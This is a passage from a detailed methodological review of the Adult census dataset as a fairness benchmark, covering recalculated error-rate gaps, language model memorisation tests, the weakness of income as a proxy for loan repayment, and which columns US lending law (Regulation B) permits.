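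The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because the error rates seem to have been calculated with the wrong denominator. The paper defines false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, but in its results the two add up to the total error rate. For women in Adult, they are 3.7 and 5.3 percent, and the total is 9.0 percent. That happens only when both rates are shares of the whole group. Equal opportunity concerns the share of high earners that a model misses. Few women in Adult are high earners, so dividing by all women makes that share look very low for them.

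The table recalculates the rates for random forests on Adult from the published figures. In "double voting", each voting model is itself a vote among many models, which leaves fewer people without a prediction.

| | Single models | Voting, unsure cases left out | Double voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported false negative gap | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| High-earning women missed | 46.5% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
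| High-earning men missed | 36.6% | 28.9% | 34.9% |
| Recalculated gap | about 10 points | about 17 points | about 10 points |

In the reported figures, the models miss men more often than women, and voting narrows the gap. In the recalculated figures, the models miss women more often, and leaving out the unsure cases widens the gap considerably. The same recalculation for logistic regression on COMPAS changes the gap between white and non-white people from the reported 2.4 points to about 16. So, at least for equal opportunity, these results don't support the claim that unfairness mostly disappears.

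The findings on self-consistency still hold, because that measure doesn't use the labels. On Adult, the average gaps moved by only a few tenths of a point when the researchers repeated the whole procedure with ten different test sets. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gap between men and women, although it may well determine the prediction for a particular man. A small difference between two interventions could also be due to chance, so anyone who reports one should train each method many times and give the spread of results.

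### Whether a ranking on Adult carries over to newer data

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on this question is mostly indirect. Some of the most useful figures are older and come from Cooper and colleagues, who also trained random forests on the Californian part of ACSIncome. The demographic parity gap between men and women was 7.4 points there and 20.0 points on Adult. The equal opportunity gap, recalculated as above, was about one point in California and about ten on Adult. A method that excels at closing large gaps would have little gap to close in California, and the resulting loss of accuracy might be hard to justify.

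*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a model trained in advance on artificial tables, with fairness as one of its aims. The paper tests the model first on ACS tasks and then on 12 tasks from other sources, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. On those 12 tasks, the model reduced three fairness gaps by 39 to 50 percent compared with a similar model built without that aim, and lost 5.2 percent of accuracy. The improvement in fairness was larger than on the ACS tasks. These figures are averages, so the model could still have done poorly on any one of the 12 tasks, including Adult.

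*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compares several ways of correcting a trained model on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, and no method was best throughout. Even on Adult alone, the ranking depended on the measures used. One method did about as well as the leader on one pair of accuracy and fairness measures, but about as poorly as a much weaker method on another pair. Because the ranking on Adult changes with the measures, it is unlikely to carry over unchanged to a different dataset.

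A direct test would run the same interventions on Adult and ACSIncome and compare how they rank on each. *Where to Intervene?* has a suitable design because it uses both datasets, along with artificial data containing six known configurations of bias. Because the bias in the artificial data is known, a researcher can check whether a method removes the bias itself or only the gap it produces. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson and Fabris, 2025) provides 44 documented tables and software for using them, which makes wider comparisons easier.

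Researchers are slowly adding newer data. Simson and colleagues looked at fairness papers from two conferences in 2023 and found that 13 used Adult and 10 used the ACS tasks, which had been available for only two years.

### Language models that have already seen Adult

Adult has been on the web since 1996, so a language model may have read the answers before anyone tests it. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this and applied them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

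| Test | What the model has to do | Result on Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Continue the file from its first rows | Memorised |
| Row completion | Continue the file from a random place | No evidence |
| Feature completion | Supply one highly distinctive value in a random row | No evidence |
| First token | Give the start of the next row at a random place | No evidence |

A positive result is close to proof of memorisation, because nobody could guess several rows of Adult exactly, including the five- or six-digit fnlwgt values. The models had evidently memorised the beginning of the file, which many tutorials print. They could also give the column names and typical values. Four of five openly available models, including Llama 3.1 405B, passed the header test too, but none passed row completion. Neither GPT model showed any sign of memorising ACSIncome data from 2022.

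To test whether this exposure improves the scores, Bordt and colleagues showed the models 20 solved examples and asked for the next label. They did this first with the data in its original form, then with some digits slightly changed, then with columns renamed and values reworded. A model that relies on memory should do worse as the data becomes less recognisable.

| Accuracy | Original | Digits changed | Renamed and reworded |
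|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 on Adult | 78% | 78% | 75% |
| GPT-4 on ACSIncome | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 on ACSIncome | 78% | 77% | 77% |

GPT-4's score on the Titanic passenger list fell from 96 to 80 percent, which is strong evidence that memory had inflated it. On Adult, the drop was two or three points with a standard error of about one, so any inflation there was small. Logistic regression reached 86 percent on Adult in the same experiment, well ahead of both language models.

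Recent studies differ on how to detect a language model's prior exposure to a dataset. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran the four older tests on six open models and found no sign of exposure to Adult. They consider this result misleading and say that their own multiple-choice tests contradict it. In these tests, the model picks either a row's missing values from five options or the one real row among five. The researchers found contamination in four of the eight datasets they examined.

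Silvestri and colleagues' basic criterion is doing better than random guessing, which is easy on a table like Adult. A model that has never seen the file can still reject a row that combines "Husband" with "Female". They accept that beating chance is only weak evidence that a model has seen the data, and they include stricter comparisons and a version with meaningless column names. For Adult, success on that version would be much stronger evidence than success on the original.

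In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-32b was shown the file name adult.csv and the first few column names, and it named the dataset and described its contents and usual purpose. The file name made this easy, but a model that can state the usual purpose can also identify the likely label. The paper recommends leaving out benchmarks that a model recognises. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found no checks for contamination in the evaluations it reviewed, including an influential one that relied on Adult and German Credit.

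A language model may have seen Adult during training, but this matters less when the model performs worse than other methods. Li and colleagues found that older interventions beat language models on Adult. Memorising the dataset would have helped the language models, so it can't explain that result. A paper that reports a language model winning on Adult needs a check, ideally on data released after the model was trained. Such data is useful only for a time, because later models may be trained on it. ACS data from 2022 was not in GPT-4's training data but is probably in that of 2026 models.

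### Why Adult is still worth running

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes a standard information sheet for fairness interventions, describes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as inappropriate benchmarks for these interventions. That goes too far if it means that nobody should run tests on these datasets.

The survey data behind Adult are better than most. Ding and colleagues, Adult's most thorough critics, praise the Census Bureau's decades of experience with survey methods and documentation, and contrast its data with machine learning datasets assembled without consent or with poorly paid labour. Most of Adult's faults come from how its creators filtered the survey and chose the label, and anyone can go back to the source data and choose differently.

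A shared dataset also helps researchers find broken methods quickly. Models train on Adult in seconds on an ordinary computer, and hundreds of papers show roughly what accuracy and gaps to expect. Chiappa and Gillam saw their correction decline on Adult to the level of a dummy classifier as training went on. A researcher can find out in an afternoon whether a new method narrows a 19-point gap there. Failure is much more informative than success, because so many methods succeed.

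Ding and colleagues also suggest a strong baseline for new methods, which applies separate cut-offs for each group to a well-tuned model built from many trees. They conjecture that no method can beat this baseline on the ACS tasks. The tree-based model is probably close to the best possible predictor, and adjusting the cut-offs is provably optimal for the best predictor. The conjecture may be wrong, but a new method that loses to this baseline on Adult needs some other advantage, such as not using sex when it makes predictions.

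### A minimum report

A paper that uses Adult to support a fairness method should report at least the following:

1. The file or package used, the number of rows, the share of positive labels, the features, and the code that prepared them.
2. The size and base rate of every group, including any groups that were merged.
3. True and false positive rates for each group, with a statement of what each rate is a share of.
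4. The demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, even if the method aims at only one of them.
5. Results for the rule that always predicts a low income, and for separate cut-offs on a well-tuned tree model.
6. The average and spread over at least ten random splits, with the same effort spent on tuning every method.
7. The order of the methods under a second reasonable preparation of the data.
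8. Results on IPUMS Adult at $50,000 and at a threshold near the median.
9. Results on ACSIncome for several states, including at least one test in a state where the model was not trained.
10. For a language model, the header test, a run with renamed columns, and a run on data released after its training.

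## Deciding whether an income label can stand for a loan outcome

Passing all the checks in this list shows how a method affects predictions of income. Many papers and tutorials go further and present Adult as credit data, using income as a proxy, or measured substitute, for loan repayment, which the dataset doesn't measure. Whether this is reasonable depends on how closely high earners resemble people who repay their loans, and on what a lender knows and does that Adult doesn't record.

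### How researchers present Adult as credit data

Fairlearn's census tutorial openly uses the income label in place of a loan outcome. It states that "we will pretend that the label indicates" repayment of a past loan, and it also assumes that a lender will use the predictions to decide who gets an offer.

In a section on bank loans, Besse and colleagues describe Adult as "realistic material" for credit risk assessment because banks use similar machine learning procedures to assess clients. Banks do use such procedures, but the same procedures work on any table with a yes-or-no label, so this argument would make Adult equally realistic for diagnosing diseases. Besse and colleagues do acknowledge that an income forecast doesn't discriminate against anyone by itself.

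The CDEI tutorial stays closer to what Adult contains. Its imaginary company wants to advertise a premium credit card to high earners, so it needs to predict who has a high income. The tutorial also warns that the data are American and date from 1994, and recommends collecting newer data for real use.

In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) compare two legal standards for judging lending algorithms. They divide lending into three prediction tasks: income, creditworthiness, and whether a lender approves a loan. They use Adult only for income, German Credit for creditworthiness, and Boston mortgage applications for approval. They admit that many of these datasets don't exactly match a consumer credit task, but defend them as common, public, and similar to lending data in their inputs. This is the most careful use of Adult in the group, though they still call the share of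 positive predictions an approval rate.

Other papers don't distinguish between an income label and a loan outcome. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) proposes a method for credit decisions and tests it on Adult, among other data. The method pairs each person with someone from the other group who has the same label and similar finances, and treats the two as equally creditworthy. On Adult, having the same label means that both people's incomes are on the same side of $50,000. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) lists Adult with four actual credit datasets as benchmarks for lending, credit scoring and "capacity-to-pay", and draws conclusions about credit scoring from all five.

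Barach treats the same label as a hiring decision. A person with an income above $50,000 becomes an applicant who advances to the next stage, and education, working hours and type of employer count as merit. The formulas work equally well for hiring and lending, which suggests that any paper using Adult to study credit can be tested by replacing "loan" with "job interview" throughout. If the experiment and its results stay the same, none of its evidence is about credit.

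Fabris and colleagues call Adult's prediction task "contrived" and see little social use in predicting income from a person's circumstances. They advise scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

### The case for the proxy

The best argument for the proxy is that people repay loans out of their income, and that American law requires credit card companies to consider it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay*, part of Regulation Z, prohibits a company from opening an account or raising a credit limit unless it considers whether the customer can make the minimum payments, given the customer's income or assets and current obligations. Under the rule, it would be unreasonable to issue a card to someone with no income or assets.

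The rule also allows a company to estimate income with a statistical model, as long as the model is sound and based on data. Predicting income is therefore a real task in lending, and doing it badly could be unfair to some groups. If a model underestimated women's incomes, for instance, women might get lower credit limits than men with the same earnings. Adult is suitable for studying this problem, though a newer survey that records incomes in dollars would be better.

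An income model should be accurate for every group, so the relevant measure is its average error in dollars among women and among men. Few fairness papers on Adult study this error, however. Demographic parity would be a strange goal for an income model, because it requires predicting high incomes equally often for men and women. Men in Adult have high incomes almost three times as often as women, so the model would have to get some people's incomes wrong.

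The rule requires a company to have policies that consider at least one of three things: debt payments relative to income, debt relative to assets, or the income left after debt payments. Even a perfect income model would supply only part of this information. The two invented applicants below show why income alone is not enough.

| | Anna | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $60,000 | $36,000 |
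| Monthly income | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Monthly debt payments | $4,200 | $300 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 84% | 10% |
| Left each month | $800 | $2,700 |
| Label under Adult's threshold | High | Low |

Brian can afford a new card more easily than Anna, but a model trained on Adult would learn to prefer people like her.

The rule also defines income more broadly than Adult does. Retirement benefits, public assistance, alimony and child support all count. Applicants aged 21 or over may also count a partner's salary if it goes into a shared account or regularly pays their expenses. A pensioner, or a stay-at-home parent who shares a partner's salary, could qualify for a card. Adult contains neither, because its filters removed everyone who did no work in the previous year.

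The CARD Act's ability-to-pay rule seldom determines who gets credit. Fulford and Stavins, in *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule* (2024), studied accounts at five large banks that together hold about half of the American credit card market. They followed a sample of accounts from their opening in January 2015 to the end of 2019. Almost all credit limits were far below what the rule would allow, so it constrained lending only to people with very low incomes or no income they could document.

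Changes in reported income also had little effect on credit limits. The bank raised the limit by at least $100 in the same month in 31 percent of cases where a cardholder reported a higher income, and in 19 percent of cases where a cardholder reported a lower one. Most increases came without new information about income, and the size of an increase depended almost not at all on how much income had changed. Banks were more likely to raise limits for people whose credit scores had improved and for those who used about half of their available credit.

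These results concern existing accounts, where the bank has already seen months of payments or missed payments and so has less need of an income figure. Income may matter more when someone first applies. Fulford and Stavins also cite a 2023 study by Blascak and Tranfaglia, which found that observable differences such as income and employment explain most of the difference in credit limits between men and women. This supports using income as a proxy, but it concerns how much banks choose to lend and is not direct evidence about who repays.

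### Predicting income, predicting default and imitating a lender

The three tasks that Gillis and colleagues separate call for different data, and a fairness measure means something different in each.

| | Income | Default | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label records | A person's earnings | What happened to a loan | What a lender decided |
| Who has a label | Everyone surveyed | People who got a loan | Everyone who applied |
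| False positive | A low earner whom the model takes for a high earner | A loan that the borrower fails to repay | An approval where the past lender refused |
| Equal opportunity | High earners in each group have equal chances | People who would repay have equal chances | People whom the past lender approved have equal chances |

The last column shows the danger in using approvals. If a lender wrongly refused many women, a model that perfectly copies its decisions will satisfy equal opportunity while continuing the discrimination. *Gender and Credit in 2020* (Fernandez and Tranfaglia, 2021) reports that American women were more likely than men to be refused credit or to get less than they had asked for. A difference in refusals doesn't prove discrimination, but it is a reason not to treat past approvals as correct answers.

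Adult contains no lending decisions. Its label is an estimate of what people earned. Employers may well have discriminated against some of the women in the data, and that may have lowered their incomes. But the income gap between men and women in the data reflects pay, hours, marriage and how the Census Bureau recorded joint tax returns, rather than anything a bank did.

The type of label also determines which interventions make sense. Massaging, for example, changes some women's labels from negative to positive before training. If the labels are past refusals and some of them were unjust, this can be seen as an attempt to restore the decision a fair lender would have made. If the labels are incomes, massaging labels a woman with a low income as having a high one, and if they are repayments, it labels someone who defaulted as having repaid. An experiment on Adult can show that massaging narrows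 a gap, but not whether the new labels are closer to the truth.

### How closely income tracks repayment

In *Are Income and Credit Scores Highly Correlated?*, Federal Reserve economists Beer, Ionescu and Li (2018) used a marketing survey that a credit agency had linked to its records, with about 215,000 observations from 2007 to 2017. They found a correlation of 0.27 between household income and credit score, or 0.29 with the logarithm of income. Income alone accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in scores.

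Among people aged 65 and under, the correlation between income and credit score rose to 0.38, which corresponds to about 14 percent of the variation in scores. Retired people weaken the relationship because many have low incomes and excellent scores. Adult contains few retired people, so the higher figure is probably the fairer one to apply to it. But all three income groups in the study had scores across the whole range. Many people in the top group scored below 680, a common dividing line for riskier borrowers.

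Beer and colleagues also report that a simple model based on credit history explained 79.6 percent of the variation in credit scores, and that adding income raised this only to 80.0 percent. Agencies calculate credit scores from credit history and leave income out, so income could hardly have improved the model. The small increase is therefore weak evidence that income can't help predict repayment once a lender knows someone's credit history. Lenders often ask for income as well as a score, which would make sense if each contains information that the other lacks.

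*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on repayment. It links credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and measures delinquency, defined as a payment at least 90 days late. Income clearly matters. Someone whose income in their twenties ranked one percentile higher was 0.35 percentage points less likely to become delinquent. At that rate, someone at the 80th percentile would be about 17 points less likely to become delinquent than someone at the 30th.

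It explains much less of the difference between groups. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people and 36 percent of white people had been delinquent in the previous four years, a gap of 37 points. Their incomes differed by about 16 percentiles on average, and

16 × 0.35 ≈ 5.6 points,

or about 15 percent of the gap. More flexible calculations raised the share that income could explain to at most 19 percent, and adding wealth raised it to 33 percent. Similar gaps remained even among people who earned more than $300,000 in every year.

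Where people grew up mattered more. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved between places at different ages and estimated that childhood surroundings account for at least half of the differences in delinquency between hometowns. Little of that effect came from higher incomes in adulthood. Parents' credit scores alone explained about a third of the gaps by race, family income and hometown. The Adult dataset contains no information about people's parents or childhoods.

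The measure of delinquency is broad. Unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills were the most common cause, followed by medical bills. Loans and credit cards accounted for a much smaller part, so the results might be different for mortgages alone. Still, a fairness method that worked perfectly on income would probably leave most of the racial gap in repayment in place, because most of that gap exists between people with similar incomes.

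### What a lender knows and Adult doesn't

The simple credit history model in Beer and colleagues' study used total debt, credit limits, the share of available credit in use, the age of the oldest account, late payments, bankruptcies and recent applications for credit. Adult has none of these columns. Popoola and Sheppard list income, credit score, length of credit history, debt relative to income, length of employment and liquid assets as typical financial features for a lending model. In Adult, income was the label, so they couldn't use it as a feature, and they had to substitute capital gains, capital losses, working hours and occupation for the typical features.

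The researchers scored how much a model's reasons changed between the two people in each pair, from 0 for identical reasons to 1 for opposite ones. On Adult, an ordinary neural network scored 0.48, and their method reduced this to 0.08. On American mortgage data from 2024, earlier methods scored between 0.36 and 0.40, and theirs only reduced this to 0.26. They suggest that regulation has already removed the most obvious bias from mortgage lending. Real financial columns may also have left the method less room to lower the score. The groups differed too, since the comparison on Adult was by sex and the one on mortgages was by race. Whatever the reason, a reader who saw only the Adult results would expect a much larger reduction on mortgages than the method achieved.

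Adult also has no data on loans. Whether someone defaults depends on the particular debt as well as the person, since someone may easily repay $500 and fail to repay $50,000. Lenders also decide what interest rate to charge, not only whether to lend. An Urban Institute study of mortgages by Goodman, Zhu and Bai found that women paid higher rates than men relative to their risk. A yes-or-no label would hide that difference because all these women received a loan.

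The missing columns are a particular problem for research on recourse, meaning the changes a refused applicant could make to get a different answer. Cavus and Yardimci compare how much men and women would have to change. A real applicant might pay off a credit card, ask for a smaller loan or wait until an old late payment matters less. On Adult, the available changes are to things like schooling, occupation and hours. These changes would make someone resemble a high earner, and some would take years. Whether men or women need fewer of them is weak evidence of who could get a loan more easily.

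People who apply for credit also differ from the workers in Adult. Fulford and Stavins note that people who open card accounts may differ from the average cardholder, and that cardholders don't represent the whole population. Fernandez and Tranfaglia report that women put off applying for credit more often than men. If the women who expected a refusal stayed away, those who applied may have been unusually likely to repay, and a dataset of applicants would show a different gap between men and women than a dataset that included everyone.

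### Selective labels

Besse and colleagues consider it an advantage that Adult records the true income label for everyone. A bank, by contrast, learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. Fabris and colleagues point out that German Credit, for example, contains only people whose applications succeeded. Popoola and Sheppard call the problem a limitation of all financial modelling.

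Selective labels can hide unfairness completely. Suppose 800 male and 800 female applicants to a bank would repay a loan. The bank has been stricter with women, so it approved 700 of these men but only 460 of these women. It then trains a new model on the loans it made.

| People who would repay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past lender approved them | 700 | 460 |
| New model accepts | 630 (90%) | 414 (90%) |
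| Past lender refused them | 100 | 340 |
| New model accepts | 50 (50%) | 170 (50%) |
| New model accepts in total | 680 of 800 (85%) | 584 of 800 (73%) |

The bank can check only the first group, where the model accepts 90 percent of both men and women and so appears to satisfy equal opportunity. Among everyone who would repay, the model's acceptance rate is 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. The model treats men and women alike within each group, but it does worse with the kind of person the bank used to refuse, and more of those people are women.

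Normal use of Adult can't reveal this weakness, because the researcher sees every label. But a researcher could simulate the problem by training a first model to stand in for the old lender, deleting the labels of everyone it would reject, and applying the fairness method to the remaining labeled data. Restoring the deleted labels would then let the researcher compare the true gap with the one measured without them. The experiment would still concern income, but it would test a difficulty that lenders face.

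### If a low income meant a default

If a high income in Adult meant that a person had repaid a loan and a low income meant that they had defaulted, 37,155 of the 48,842 people in the dataset would have defaulted. The default rate would be 76 percent overall, 70 percent for men and 89 percent for women.

If an income of $50,000 or less stood for a default, no lender could survive the default rate in the Adult data. A bank that lent everyone the same amount for a year and recovered nothing from those who defaulted would have to charge the other borrowers about 318 percent interest to get its money back. If it lent only to women, it would have to charge 815 percent.

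Real default rates depend on the type of debt and the length of the tracking period, so the table gives several for comparison.

| Group | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, with the label read as repayment | "Default" | 76% |
| Credit card customers in Taiwan | Missed payment | 22% |
| American student loan borrowers, 2025 | Delinquent | 25% |
| White Americans by age 30 | Any bill 90 days late in four years | 36% |
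| Black Americans by age 30 | Any bill 90 days late in four years | 73% |

The Taiwanese figure follows from the label balance Le Quy and colleagues report. The student loan figure comes from the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, which presents it as a crisis in the title *Student loan delinquency spikes to record 25 percent under Trump*. Only the figure for Black Americans comes close to Adult's. That figure covers every kind of bill over four years, so the share who failed to repay any particular loan must be much lower.

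The error in the base rate also changes how fairness methods behave. On Adult, a model with the usual cut-off of 0.5 predicts the negative label for most people. Where most people repay, the same cut-off accepts almost everyone, so the acceptance rates of any two groups are almost bound to be close. Cavus and Yardimci found that the disparate impact ratio for sex on Adult was between 0.32 and 0.33 for all three types of model, before any intervention. On Give Me Credit, a credit dataset, the ratio comparing younger people with older ones was between 0.96 and 1.00. A method that narrows the gap on Adult has almost no gap to narrow on Give Me Credit until someone raises the cut-off, as a real lender would.

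With IPUMS Adult, a researcher could make the base rate more realistic by lowering the income threshold until about 80 percent of people have the positive label. This is a sensible extra test of how a method behaves when positives are common. But being below the threshold still doesn't mean that a person defaulted on a loan, and the gap between men and women is still a gap in income.

### Whether women really repay less often

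If the income label in Adult stood for loan repayment, women would have repaid only 0.36 times as often as men. Real credit records show a small difference between the sexes, and which sex does better depends on the type of debt.

The Federal Reserve's *Gender-Related Differences in Credit Use and Credit Scores* (2018) uses the same linked marketing survey as Beer and colleagues. It compares about 3,800 single men with 3,900 single women, all aged 21 to 40, and leaves out married couples because they usually make financial decisions together. The women were slightly more likely to have been delinquent at some point. The rates were 29.3 percent for women and 25.5 percent for men aged 21 to 30, and 33.9 and 29.8 percent for those aged 31 to 40. If a good outcome means never having been delinquent, the ratio of women's rate to men's in the older group is 66.1 / 70.2, or 0.94.

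Credit scores followed the same pattern, with women scoring about 18 points lower than men on a scale from 501 to 990. The difference shrank to 11 points for men and women of similar age, education, race and income, and disappeared once the comparison included their credit histories. Bankruptcy was more common among men than women in their twenties, but more common among women in their thirties. The cause of the remaining differences is hard to determine because the survey didn't distinguish people who had never married from those who had divorced, and divorce may harm women's finances more than men's.

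For mortgages, the difference is small and in the opposite direction. *Women Are Better Than Men at Paying Their Mortgages*, a Credit.com article, summarises the Urban Institute study, which covered 17 million men and 13 million women. If a man borrowing alone had a 6 percent chance of default, a woman with the same characteristics would have a 5.8 percent chance. This compares people who are alike in other ways, so it doesn't show that women as a whole default less, but it does make it very unlikely that they default much more.

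The Taiwanese credit card data in Cavus and Yardimci's study also seem to favour women. The published disparate impact ratios, between 0.57 and 0.72, make sense only if a positive prediction means a missed payment. Nearly four fifths of these customers made their payments, so if a positive prediction meant repayment, a model would give one to most men and women alike, and a ratio that low would be almost impossible. In that case the models predicted missed payments less often for women than for men, even though the ratio looks like a milder version of the gap in Adult. Reweighing raised the ratio from 0.57 to 0.78 for logistic regression, which would mean that women gained predictions of default relative to men, whereas a similar rise on Adult means that they gain predictions of a high income.

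A method that only closes gaps between groups can therefore help women on Adult and hurt them on a loan dataset. Anyone who switches datasets needs to check first which group has the better outcomes.

Adult also gives a misleading idea of which gaps are large. The table compares the share of people with the bad outcome.

| | Adult: income of $50,000 or less | Repayment records: delinquent |
|---|---|---|
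| Men | 70% | 30% |
| Women | 89% | 34% |
| Gap | 19 points | 4 points |
| White people | 75% | 36% |
| Black people | 88% | 73% |
| Gap | 13 points | 37 points |

In Adult, the gap by sex is wider than the gap between white and Black people, while in repayment records the gap by race is several times wider than the gap by sex. The figures for men and women in the last column are for single people aged 31 to 40, and those for race are from Bakker and colleagues, who used a different definition and different people. These differences are not enough to explain so large a contrast. Many fairness papers use only Adult's sex column, so they study the comparison for which income is the worst guide to repayment.

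### When a loan harms the borrower

A false positive in an experiment on Adult has no effect on the person, but when a lender makes the same kind of mistake, the borrower ends up with a debt they can't repay. A bankruptcy can stay on an American credit report for up to ten years. Protect Borrowers reports that the credit scores of people with delinquent student loans fell by an average of 57 points in the first three quarters of 2025. For two million people who previously had fairly good credit, the average fall was 100 points.

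Liu and co-authors examined what this means for fairness in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They considered a lender whose decisions change people's credit scores: a borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses them. If someone repays with probability p, the expected change in their score is

p × points gained − (1 − p) × points lost.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting removes 150. A loan then raises the score on average only if p, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes a profit on average only if p is above 80 percent.

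| Chance of repayment | Borrower's score, on average | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Rises | Gains |
| 67% to 80% | Rises | Loses |
| Below 67% | Falls | Loses |

A fairness condition that makes the lender approve more people from a disadvantaged group helps that group as long as the extra borrowers fall in the middle row. If the lender has to approve people further down, the loans lower the group's average score. Liu and co-authors showed that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can lower it, even where a lender seeking only profit would have done no harm. Both conditions can also help, depending on how likely people in each group are to repay.

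If a model predicts high incomes for a quarter of the men in Adult and reaches a disparate impact ratio of 0.8, at least 45 percent of its positive predictions for women must be wrong, as calculated earlier. If the label meant repayment, the women who received loans would lose an average of at least 27 credit score points, given the gains and losses assumed above. Most papers would report an intervention that achieved this ratio as fairer, even though it would have damaged the credit of the women it was meant to help.

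The ranking of methods can also change. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the reject option found more high earners than ordinary training did, but wrongly accepted about three times as many low earners. If each correct acceptance earned $1 and each wrong one lost $4, ordinary training would lose about $6 per hundred applicants and the reject option about $50, even though their accuracy differed by only seven percentage points. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a paper that uses Adult to make a point about lending should at least state what each mistake would cost the lender and the borrower, and show whether its preferred method still performs better with those costs included.

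## Checking which columns a lender could lawfully use

An American lender that accepted income as a proxy for repayment would still have to drop or restrict seven of Adult's 14 feature columns. The main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers every kind of credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules in Regulation B. If a fairness paper ignores these rules, its accuracy figures describe a model that no American lender could lawfully use.

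### What Regulation B says about each attribute

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for bank examiners, quotes the statute's ban on discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Regulation B treats some of these attributes more strictly than others.

The strictest rule covers race, sex and national origin. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider them "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless another law permits or requires it. Usually the lender may not ask about them either. The main exceptions are mortgages, where regulators use the answers for monitoring, and a lender's tests of its own compliance. A credit card company therefore normally has no column for sex or race. It may consider an applicant's immigration status, but it may not refuse someone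 for coming from a particular country. Adult records country of birth but not immigration status.

Lenders must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. They may consider marital status only to work out the lender's legal rights, for example whether a spouse has a claim on a house that secures the loan. They generally may not ask about it for an individual, unsecured loan, except in states where spouses own property jointly by law. On a joint application they may ask, but only using the terms "married," "unmarried" and "separated." Adult's column distinguishes divorced, widowed and never-married people, a distinction that a lender's form must not encourage applicants to make.

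Under a special rule for age, a lender may use it as a variable in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound," provided that applicants aged 62 or over score at least as well as the most favored younger group. Suppose a system gives 20 points to people under 30, 45 points to people from 30 to 61, and 35 points to people 62 or over. The lender would have to raise the 35 to at least 45 to comply. Incomes in Adult tend to be lower near retirement, so a model trained on it without a constraint would probably break the rule too. A lending test on Adult should therefore divide people at 62. Barach's split at 40 comes from employment law.

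A model trained only on Adult would not qualify for the special rule on age. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the Federal Reserve's copy, makes each lender responsible for validating its system on its own data. A system that falls short of the standard counts as "judgmental," and the lender may then use age only to interpret other facts, such as time in a job, or to favor an older applicant.

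A rule about part-time work also affects Adult's hours column. A lender may consider how much an applicant earns and whether the income will last, but it may not discount income because it comes from a part-time job, or penalize applicants because their only earnings come from one. A model that deducts points for short hours seems to do this. The CDEI tutorial, written in Britain, calls hours a "legitimate risk factor," but an American lender could not safely treat them as one.

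### Sorting the 14 columns

The table applies these rules to an individual applying for an unsecured loan. The column names and values come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. No regulator has ruled on the Adult dataset, so the less obvious entries are judgment calls.

| Column | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| race | Barred | Protected attribute |
| sex | Barred | Protected attribute |
| native-country | Barred | Country of birth indicates national origin |
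| marital-status | Barred | Protected attribute |
| relationship | Barred | "Husband" and "Wife" give both sex and marital status, and "Unmarried" gives marital status |
| age | Restricted | Allowed in a sound scoring system that does not penalize people aged 62 or over |
| hours-per-week | Restricted | Penalizing short hours penalizes part-time work; also differs by sex |
| education | Usable | No specific rule |
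| education-num | Usable | Repeats education |
| capital-gain | Usable | Investment income, though part of Adult's label |
| capital-loss | Usable | Investment losses |
| occupation | Usable but revealing | Men or women dominate many of the categories |
| workclass | Usable but revealing | A missing value often marks a retired person or a student |
| fnlwgt | Usable but revealing | The Census Bureau adjusts it by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin |

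The last entry is a technicality, because loan applicants don't have survey weights. Occupation matters more, because a lender may ask about it and a model can use it to recover much of the information in the deleted sex column. In Adult, nearly all craft and repair workers are men, and nearly all private household workers are women.

### How much accuracy depends on marital status

Marital status is one of the most informative columns in Adult. In the training file, about 45 percent of husbands and wives have the positive label, against about 7 percent of everyone else. Both figures are below 50 percent, so a model using only this column would predict a low income for everybody, and the column wouldn't improve accuracy. But combined with schooling or occupation, being married can raise a person's predicted probability of a high income above 50 percent.

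*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) has the clearest published figures. Främling trained a gradient boosting model that was 86.2 percent accurate on Adult and measured each column's importance in several ways, including the Shapley value, which divides each prediction among the columns according to how much each contributes on average.

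| Column | Share of total importance (Shapley) |
|---|---|
| Marital status | 22.7% |
| Education | 17.8% |
| Capital gain | 14.0% |
| Occupation | 12.8% |
| Age | 12.2% |
| Hours per week | 7.7% |
| Capital loss | 5.0% |
| Sex | 2.7% |
| Relationship | 2.4% |
| Type of employer | 2.2% |
| Native country | 0.5% |
| Race | 0.0% |

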